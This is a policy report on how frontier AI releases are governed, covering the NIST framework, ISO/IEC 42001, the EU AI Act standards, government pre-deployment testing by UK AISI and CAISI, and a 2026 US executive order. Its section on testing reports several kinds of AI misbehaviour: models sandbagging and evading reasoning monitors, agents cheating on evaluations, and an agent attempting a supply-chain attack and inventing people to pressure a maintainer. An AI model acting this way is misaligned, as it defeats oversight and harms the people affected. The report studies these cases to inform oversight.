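The ordered deletions would not change much. Version 1.0 has a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility (Govern 3) and an outcome on the environmental impact of training and managing models (Measure 2.12), but it does not mention misinformation or climate change by name. NIST could remove both provisions without altering its advice on release or risk tolerance. A full revision could change more, and NIST had already planned a formal review by 2028.

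The plan gave NIST other work on standards and testing, which NIST (2026) listed in slides from March. The agency was to:

- publish guidelines for federal agencies to evaluate AI systems;
- support research on measuring AI and maintain evaluations related to national security;
- examine Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points;
- create technical standards for high-security AI data centres;
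- consider turning its programme for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline.

The data-centre standards could help developers protect model weights, and better measurement could improve their release decisions. None of these tasks involves setting a limit on the risk of models that US companies release.

### Who uses the framework?

Reliable figures on adoption are scarce. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* claims that 78% of large enterprises implementing AI cite the framework, but gives no source. Even if the number is right, a company can cite the framework without following it.

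Governments show clearer signs of finding the framework useful. The State Department published a profile on AI and human rights, and Japanese and Arabic translations are available. These show that the framework has spread as a common vocabulary, which was one of NIST's aims, but not that it has changed any company's decision about a model.

Contracts could give the framework more force, because a supplier that had agreed to follow it could lose business by ignoring it. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that federal contracting has incorporated the framework by reference, and that NIST profiles have tended to move from voluntary guidance into procurement language. The effect would depend on the contract's wording, because a supplier could still choose its own risk tolerance if the contract did not specify one.

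Some state laws give companies credit for using NIST's guidance. AI Era names Colorado, Texas and Virginia, although Virginia is probably a mistake, since the governor vetoed the state's AI bill in March 2025. Under the Texas law, a company accused of a violation can defend itself by showing that it found the problem through an internal review while substantially complying with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, included a similar defence for companies that discover and fix a violation. These defences give companies a reason to adopt the framework's procedures and keep records, but don't require them to set a low tolerance for risk.

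### Can a company fail to follow it?

A company using the framework can choose which outcomes to pursue, set its own risk tolerance, assess itself and accept whatever risk remains. An outsider would find it hard to show that such a company had failed to follow the framework. The framework also has no certification, whereas an auditor can refuse to certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

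It is hard, but possible, for a developer to fail to follow the framework. If Company A in the example had released the model at 2% without changing its 1% tolerance, it would have gone against Measure 2.6. But only people who could see both the tolerance and the test results, such as an employee or a court that obtained the company's records, could identify the breach.

NIST kept the framework flexible so that it would work for any AI technology and for organisations of every size. It offered "a catalog of outcomes and approaches" instead of uniform requirements. Acceptable risk varies greatly between uses, and experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure risk. NIST acknowledged that using the framework would not by itself create the right incentives, and it left evaluations of whether the framework works for later.

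This is a good defence of a document that has to cover everything from video compression to medical software, since a single limit would make little sense for all of them. It is less persuasive for frontier models, which come from a few companies and pose similar dangers. NIST could have proposed a common limit for those companies in AI 800-1, where it would have suited the document's purpose and narrower scope. NIST may have thought the science too weak, as the draft calls methods for evaluating safeguards "nascent". But companies have to set their limits using the same weak science, and they have a commercial interest in where those limits fall.

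## What do the international and European standards add?

International and European standards add outside checks and legal weight, which the NIST framework lacks. An auditor can check whether a company follows ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI. Companies that follow certain European standards gain an advantage under the EU's AI Act. But none of these standards sets a level of risk at which a developer must hold back a frontier model. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company runs its AI work, and the European standards cover high-risk uses such as hiring.

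### Inside the ISO/IEC committee

ISO and the IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, which they set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, DIN in Germany and SAC in China, and each has one vote. Companies such as Amazon and OpenAI cannot vote, but their staff can join the delegations that national bodies send. Delegates also come from universities, consultancies, government agencies and campaign groups. ISO does not pay delegates, so their employers usually cover their time and travel.

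A new standard normally goes through five stages:

1. **Proposal.** Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the project, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. **Working draft.** A small group of experts writes the text.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies send comments, which the group has to resolve.
4. **Draft international standard.** National bodies vote over 12 weeks and can still ask for technical changes.
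5. **Final draft.** National bodies vote yes or no over eight weeks. The committee can skip this stage if the previous vote went well.

The process often takes about three years. In the last two stages, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 30 participating countries vote and nobody else does, eight of them can block a draft that the other 22 support. These rules encourage drafters to settle on wording that almost everyone can accept, which makes a strict limit on risk less likely.

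The process is also slow compared with the development of frontier models. The vote in the fourth stage alone lasts 84 days, while Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 are dated 69 days apart.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to direct its AI work. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it. The standard has the same basic structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows those can reuse much of its paperwork.

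The organisation decides which parts of its business the system covers. It then assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people and society, carries out internal audits, and corrects any faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and incident reporting. The organisation can leave some out if it explains why.

Under one control, which directly concerns release, the organisation should write a deployment plan and make sure that a system meets the appropriate requirements before deploying it. But the organisation largely decides what those requirements are.

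A company that wants a certificate hires a private certification firm, because ISO does not certify companies itself. The firm's auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. The company must correct any serious failure before it can get the certificate. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

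In the example from the section on the NIST framework, Company B set its limit at 5% and released a model that complied with 2% of harmful requests. An auditor could check that B had recorded its limit, run the tests and obtained approval from the right manager. If B had done so, the auditor would have little reason to object to the release, even if 5% was far too high for the danger involved. But if B had broken its own limit, an auditor who sampled the records of that release could find out. This is an improvement on the NIST framework, under which an outsider might never see either number.

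The certificate lists the organisation, the activities it covers and the dates when it is valid. It does not certify that any particular model is safe, because the auditor examines the company's procedures and does not red-team its models. A company can also limit the certificate to some of its products, so buyers need to check what it covers.

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. A certificate issued that month would normally run until January 2028, so Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 under it even though the model did not exist at the first audit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also hold certificates for some of their AI services.

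Three other standards from SC 42 support this one:

- **ISO/IEC 23894** (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk, based on ISO's general guidance on risk for any organisation. Companies cannot get a certificate for following it.
- **ISO/IEC 42005** (2025) explains how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, including when to do the assessment and what to record. It is also guidance.
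- **ISO/IEC 42006** (2025) sets requirements for the firms that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. It came out about six months after Anthropic's certificate, so the first auditors had to rely on more general rules.

### The European route

Since 1985, EU product laws have often stated general requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems. The European Commission described the procedure in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

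The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, drafts them. National standards bodies then collect public comments and vote. The Commission assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the cited standard get a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method meets those requirements.

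The Commission can't write the technical content of these standards. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers, where they explain the law and point out problems early. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have been a much quicker way to get a quality management standard, but the Commission decided it was unsuitable, so JTC 21 had to write its own. The decision was partly due to different concepts of risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a company's risk of losing money or customers. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An unfair hiring tool might be a small risk to the company that sells it but a serious one to the people it rejects. The difference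 is not absolute, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on people.

### The European drafts in late 2026

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the first finished standard written to support the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. It is meant to help them meet Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft (hence the "pr").

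| Stage | Quality management | Risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Public enquiry | Began on 30 October 2025 | Draft issued for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Adoption | 12 July 2026 | Still a draft in October 2026 |
| Presumption of conformity | From 14 October 2026 | None yet |

The European drafts on quality management and risk management both arrived late. The Commission's first request, in 2023, set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which it later moved to the end of August. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, even the enquiry on the quality management draft was due by 10 September, but it began 50 days late. DIN's *AI Risk Management* gives April 2024 as the start of the risk management project, so JTC 21 took about two years to produce a draft for public comment. That draft relies on an unfinished standard on logging, transparency and human oversight.

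In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft and found faults in the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and the way they fitted together. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical board let JTC 21 publish a standard after a successful enquiry without a separate final vote, and let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts.

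### How the delay changed the AI Act

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies would have had to comply without the standards that were meant to explain how. On 8 July, less than a month before the deadline, the EU signed an amending law that gave them more time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set these dates:

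- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, a delay of 16 months;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, a delay of a year.

The law attributes the delay both to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. The original date might therefore have been postponed even if the standards had been ready.

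The delay also has a lasting effect, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. For example, a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could avoid requirements that would apply to a rival's tool launched a month later.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argued that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. This is fair for the standards, because moving the deadline did not make them easier to write. But the final law fixes the new dates, so the duties apply even if JTC 21 is late again. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with these dates as the latest possible ones.

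### What the risk management draft requires

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft issued for public comment, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider first describes the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. It then identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, tests the system and adds controls. After that, it judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable, both individually and together. It continues to collect information after release.

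The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies could therefore set different limits, as they could under the NIST framework, but they would have less freedom because a provider must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The AI Act also requires companies to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. A company that raised its limit after a bad result would have trouble reconciling this with the law.

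No single limit would suit every AI system, which is a simpler explanation for the missing limit than industry lobbying. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has almost identical wording because no single limit would suit every device either. However, outside bodies review the manufacturer's judgement for many of the riskier medical devices. Under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, and biometrics is the only listed category where an outside body may have to take part.

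For high-risk systems, law and standards together still do better on the four-part test than any of the voluntary texts. They cover the system, they forbid a launch if the remaining risk is unacceptable, regulators can challenge the provider's judgement, and a breach can lead to a fine. Unfortunately, they do this only for systems with a particular use, and a frontier model on its own is not such a system.

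### Why there is no standard for releasing a frontier model

The Commission's current request to JTC 21 concerns high-risk systems. This follows from the Act's origins in product safety law, in which the maker states what a product is for and then looks for ways it could cause harm. That approach works well for a hiring tool, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every use in advance. The code of practice currently covers the Act's separate duties for such models, and the Act allows for harmonised standards on those duties later.

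A frontier model can still be part of a high-risk system. If a company builds a hiring tool on Claude or GPT, the finished tool has to meet the high-risk requirements. The company might demand information from the model's developer or choose another model. But the requirements affect one use of the model, after the developer has decided to release it.

The international standards concentrate on organisations for a different reason. A rule about who approves a release can suit both a bank and an AI laboratory and remain useful for a decade, whereas a maximum score on a virology test would suit very few companies and might be obsolete by the time the standard was approved. Management standards are therefore easier to agree on, but they leave the developer to set the maximum score, which is the most important number.

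Several organisations are working on subjects closer to frontier models:

- **SC 42** has been developing a series of standards on testing AI, including a part on red-teaming. It could make tests more consistent without saying which results should stop a release.
- **ETSI**, the European telecommunications standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in 2025. They could help developers protect their weights, but they deal with cybersecurity and not with what a model can help its users do.
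- **NIST** writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it revises with public comments before offering them to standards bodies. Their subjects include testing AI and documenting models. The Commerce Department has also told CAISI to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.
- **The Frontier Model Forum** has published reports on capability tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. These come closest to the release decision, but they are accounts of good practice from an association of developers, and no national bodies voted on them.

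In the 2023 White House commitments, companies also pledged to work with standards bodies on ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, as ANSI noted at the time. They made no similar pledge to develop a common standard for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release.

### Are the committees too slow?

JTC 21 was clearly too slow for the original AI Act timetable, and the Commission has said so. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* recounts that the Commission pressed the committee for the "long-overdue" standards.

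JTC 21 had a difficult job, because engineers have little experience of turning a right such as non-discrimination into a test. Comments also take time to resolve, and ignoring them would sacrifice one of the main advantages of a standard over a company's own policy. The committee eventually sped up, finishing the quality management standard about six months before the January 2027 publication date that iTeh Standards listed when the draft entered its enquiry.

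These replies are persuasive for general processes, which change slowly, but they would not help much with thresholds for frontier models, where even an unusually quick standard would probably be several model generations out of date. A standard could set the procedure and require a smaller expert body to update the thresholds every few months. Governments could also act without a committee. Under the AI Act, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

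### Does industry have too much influence?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated JTC 21. In January 2025 it had reported that more than half of the committee's roughly 140 members came from companies or consultancies. The Commission replied by citing a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had started in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

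The two figures may contradict each other less than they seem to. An independent expert could be a consultant with technology companies as clients, and some participants may not have answered the survey. Outsiders cannot settle the question because JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the committee's code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

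A head count is also a poor measure of influence, because large companies can pay people to attend meetings for years and to join several national delegations. In slides from a January training event, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC complained that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. It pointed out that national bodies cast the votes and that it did not have 34 experts, one for each body. It described its formal right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but said it had little force. The Commission gives ETUC about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, only part of which concerns AI.

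The Commission answered that companies have the necessary technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards, so their central role is reasonable. Other groups also have some power in JTC 21. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for the quality and risk management standards, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start.

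The need for expertise is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to keep their representatives' names from the public. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude AI developers from JTC 21. That is true of a ban on conflicts, but publishing each expert's employer and clients would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which depends partly on selling standards.

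The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so the public has no overriding right to see them. A standard has legal effect only once the Commission cites it. By then the committee has finished writing it, and a member of the public who finds a problem has to persuade a government or the European Parliament to object. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

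## What happens when a government tests a model before release?

Government institutes in the United States and Britain examine AI models directly, often before release, whereas standards committees only describe how a company should manage its testing. Under voluntary agreements, a developer gives an institute early access, and the institute's staff look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The developer can see the findings before launch, but neither institute can block a release.

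### How the institutes began

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It started with little more than the Bletchley statement on testing, and later reported "real engagement from the leading companies". The US Commerce Department also created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In April 2024, the two governments agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and model access. The American institute signed its first company agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, that August.

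When the Trump administration turned the American institute into CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But CAISI continued to test models. On 5 May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The British institute announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day.

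CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its testing. In April 2026, the administration pushed out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days over ties to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, Fall was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year.

### Two early tests, step by step

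In late 2024, the two institutes published detailed accounts of two joint tests. The models are long out of date, but the accounts show how these tests work.

The first test examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The institutes had access for a "limited period" before release and did not give the number of days. Outside reviewers of AI models have had anything from less than a week to more than 20 working days. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe four steps:

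1. Staff ran trial versions of the tests on a small set of tasks and read the results, looking for problems that might be hiding the model's abilities.
2. They adjusted the instructions and the test software to fix those problems.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results and wrote up their findings.

The first two steps matter because a model can fail for trivial reasons, such as putting a command in the wrong format. Without these steps, a dangerous model might look harmless.

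In some tests, the model answered questions, and another AI model usually graded the answers. In others, it worked as an agent on a virtual computer, using software tools until it finished the task or ran out of steps. Scientists also watched it work, and red-teamers tried to make it answer harmful requests.

The second test, of OpenAI's o1, followed much the same procedure but did not cover safeguards. Experts from the National Security Agency and three other US agencies helped with the cybersecurity and biology tests. The table compares each model with the best older model that the institutes tested alongside it. The figures come from two reports by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

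| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

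Many of these differences are too small to mean much. On the public cybersecurity challenges, Claude solved 13 out of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. The standard error, a measure of how much a score might vary with a different sample of tasks, was about

√(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.074,

or 7 percentage points, so a gap of 2.5 points tells us almost nothing. The result for o1 is more convincing. It solved every challenge that any of the comparison models solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them could.

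The scores also depended heavily on how the institutes ran the tests. Both exercises included the same four older models, including the upgraded Claude. None scored above 47% on general reasoning in the first exercise, but the best scored 58% in the second. The upgraded Claude averaged 57% at improving machine learning models the first time and no more than 49% the second. The institutes had presumably changed the tasks or the software around the models. For o1, the published score on the apprentice-level tasks is 36% in the summary but 46% in the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). A company that wanted to use such a score as a threshold for release would first have to keep the test conditions the same.

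The results on biology and safeguards were more worrying. Claude did worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice biology questions, but with specialist software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute withheld its biology findings. Both institutes could usually get around the safeguards in the version they tested, and they said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

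Anthropic and OpenAI received the initial findings before release. The institutes' summaries do not mention any changes the companies made in response. The public learned the results 28 days after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. In both technical reports, the institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

### A test in 2026

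The British institute tested whether people could still monitor GPT-6 Astra, which shows how much the subject matter of testing has changed. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This works less well if the model can reason without writing anything down or can control what it writes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the institute's main findings:

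- Without written reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems with a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes, a measure based on how long problems take people. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, was 3.6 minutes.
- When told to keep its written reasoning within a given constraint, Astra did so in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its control was much weaker over longer stretches.
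- Its reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models, though generally still understandable.
- Up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra could do so. It ran out of time to finish testing Astra as an agent, and it warned that the mathematics result might be too high because Astra's training data could have included some of the problems.

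OpenAI published these findings on 3 September 2026, the day it released Astra. It also introduced a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions when customers use it with tools. But OpenAI said it designed its new safeguards based on its own internal use of Astra, so the British findings may have had little effect on the release.

On 28 September, the institute published another evaluation. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's own tests had found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries. Both results could be right because they come from different scenarios, but only OpenAI's favourable result was available to people deciding whether to use Astra on launch day.

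### What a test can miss

Testers face other problems besides short deadlines. UK AISI has found that giving agents more computing power changes which tasks they can solve, so a tester who uses too little may underestimate a model. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In another experiment, an AI agent inside a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and reconstructed some of its research activities. A model that can tell who is testing it might behave differently during the test.

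A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, though the same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this shows only that it can sandbag. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to.

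Testing can itself be dangerous. The British institute switches off the developer's filters against cyber misuse to measure the full extent of a model's abilities, and until recently it also gave some agents open access to the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

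Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent left instructions that later ones used, so the 9 runs are not independent evidence of how often this would happen. Some tasks were also faulty and made it seem necessary to go beyond the intended scope.

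The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert. It has since tightened its rules on internet access and begun introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. These changes are sensible, but they may make the tests slightly less realistic.

### What the agreements contain

Most of what the public knows about the American agreements comes from announcements. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

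The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. They also allow CAISI to test models in classified environments, where its staff can use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks that a company's own testers might never see. Experts from other parts of government contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, which had members from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST.

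CAISI gets this access in exchange for confidentiality, and it has published the results of only a few of its more than 40 evaluations. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report on an unreleased model could help competitors and attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company fixed the problems CAISI found.

Transformer points out that neither the companies nor the federal government has a legal duty to follow CAISI's advice. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's most advanced models days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June 2026, but the results apparently had little influence on that decision. Under the four-part test, the agreements let someone other than the developer examine the model, but they set no known condition for withholding it and no penalty for ignoring the findings.

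### Testing Chinese models without an agreement

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download, and it can take as long as it likes. It has evaluated Chinese models this way, including DeepSeek's, and has published much more about them than about unreleased American ones. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) praised this work for publicly comparing Chinese and American models and for revealing significant security weaknesses.

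These evaluations come after the developer has released the weights, so they cannot affect the decision to release. They can still help a company choose which model to use or a government judge how far behind its rivals are. In July 2026, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cybersecurity. The British institute separately estimated that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, that gap was 6 to 10 months. A danger that testers find in a closed frontier model may therefore appear in a downloadable one within about half a year.

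CAISI has an incentive to make Chinese models look worse, since the administration wants American AI to dominate. Publishing its methods helps address suspicions of bias, because other researchers can download the same model and repeat the tests.

In June 2026, the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports while officials implemented the executive order of 2 June, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the order as creating a separate voluntary review of advanced models before release. Senator Budd called for CAISI to resume publishing. The Kimi K3 results came out the next month on the British institute's website.

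### The international network

In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July 2026. Its members have mainly worked on how to test models jointly.

For the first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to NIST. One test measured performance in fourteen languages. The institutes knew that two of the tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but they wanted to learn how to test jointly. Their experts met every week to compare results.

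A later exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, while Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. The aim was again to improve the testing methods.

The institutes need common testing methods. Scores in the 2024 tests changed with the way the tests were set up, so two institutes could easily reach different conclusions about the same model. Common methods would make it harder for a company to dismiss an unwelcome result or to prefer the institute with the easiest test. But the network has no role in approving releases, and its joint exercises do not give every member access to unreleased models. Members that want access have to negotiate with the companies or work closely with an institute that already has it.

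### Are the institutes large enough?

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer.

A rough calculation shows how little CAISI's budget is. If each of the five companies with agreements released a major model every 69 days, the interval between Anthropic's last two Mythos system cards, CAISI would have about

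5 × (365 ÷ 69) ≈ 26 models

to test each year. Its entire budget would come to about $570,000 per model, and it also has to pay for standards work, research and evaluations of foreign models. Real release schedules vary, and not every model needs a full test. But as agents take on longer tasks, each test needs more computing power, so the cost per model will probably rise.

Funding appears to affect how many vulnerabilities a government body finds. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, whose findings could be classified or unpublished. Still, the British institute has three times CAISI's staff and can be expected to find more.

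A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law, making it harder for an administration to sideline. Another draft bill would authorise $100 million. More funding would not oblige companies to act on CAISI's findings.

### Is access worth having without a veto?

The best argument for these tests is that a developer usually wants to fix a serious fault once it knows about it. A weakness that lets criminals misuse a model is bad for business and may be easy to fix before launch. OpenAI already works this way with private red-teamers, who send it the attacks they find so that it can reproduce and block them. Government testers can add knowledge that private firms lack, particularly about weapons and state hackers. Testing also gives officials some idea of what a model can do before it is released, which is useful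 even if the company changes nothing.

A power to block releases would also have drawbacks. Companies now often provide models with their safeguards removed, but a developer facing a possible veto might share less information and supply only the version most likely to pass. The tests are also still too unreliable for a government to decide whether a product can go on sale based on a single score.

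This argument works well for faults that a company can fix cheaply. It is much weaker when the fix requires a long delay or the loss of a profitable feature, because the company's interests may then differ from the public's.

The other objection is that the tests give a company the government's apparent approval in return for very little. A customer who hears that two governments tested a model may assume that it passed, even though there was no pass mark and the testers explicitly declined to call the model safe. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* describes "significant shortcomings" in the 2024 results for Claude, but the model had already been on sale for four weeks when those results became public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally against accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional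 faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

Publishing the main results on the day of release would answer much of this objection. Testers could leave out details that would help an attacker, and readers could see what the government had found and how long it had spent testing. Readers now often depend on the company for this information. OpenAI published the British findings on Astra, including the unfavourable ones, but in its system card for o1 it mentioned that the two governments had tested the model without including their results.

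## What does the US testing framework of 2026 ask of developers?

The framework is voluntary and covers AI models with strong hacking abilities. Participating developers are expected to give the US government access to these models for up to 30 days before any other outside partner, and to choose those partners together with officials. President Trump called for the framework in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, and officials finished it in August. The White House kept it private, so outsiders have to infer most of its contents from the order. Critics say the arrangement amounts to licensing.

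### From Mythos to the order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at cybersecurity tasks, including ones useful to hackers. Such a model can find flaws in a bank's software, which the bank can then repair or a criminal can use to break in. Whoever gets the model first has an advantage, and the order is mostly an attempt to make sure that defenders get it before attackers.

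The White House began briefing companies the next month. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI attended a session on a Tuesday, along with cloud providers, chip companies and banks. They also reported that Trump might sign an order that Thursday, 21 May. He did not sign it, apparently because he thought it regulated too much.

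According to Tom's Hardware, the May draft gave the government 90 days with a model, and the June order cut this to 30. Little else about the review seems to have changed. Lawfare, a legal publication, had called the draft's section on reviewing models "conspicuously hands-off", because developers could choose whether to take part.

The cut matters a great deal to a company that releases models often. At the 69-day interval between Anthropic's last two Mythos system cards, a 90-day review of the first model would still have been running when the second came out, while a 30-day review takes up

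30 ÷ 69 ≈ 43%

of the interval. The real delay could be shorter, because a company can continue its own tests while the government has access.

### The procedure

The order's text, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a procedure with four parts:

1. **Benchmark.** Officials develop a classified way to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what level of ability is high enough to count.
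2. **Designation.** A developer can ask whether a model, even one still in development, reaches that level. If it does, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it a "covered frontier model".
3. **Government access.** The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together select outside organisations that will get the model early, in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

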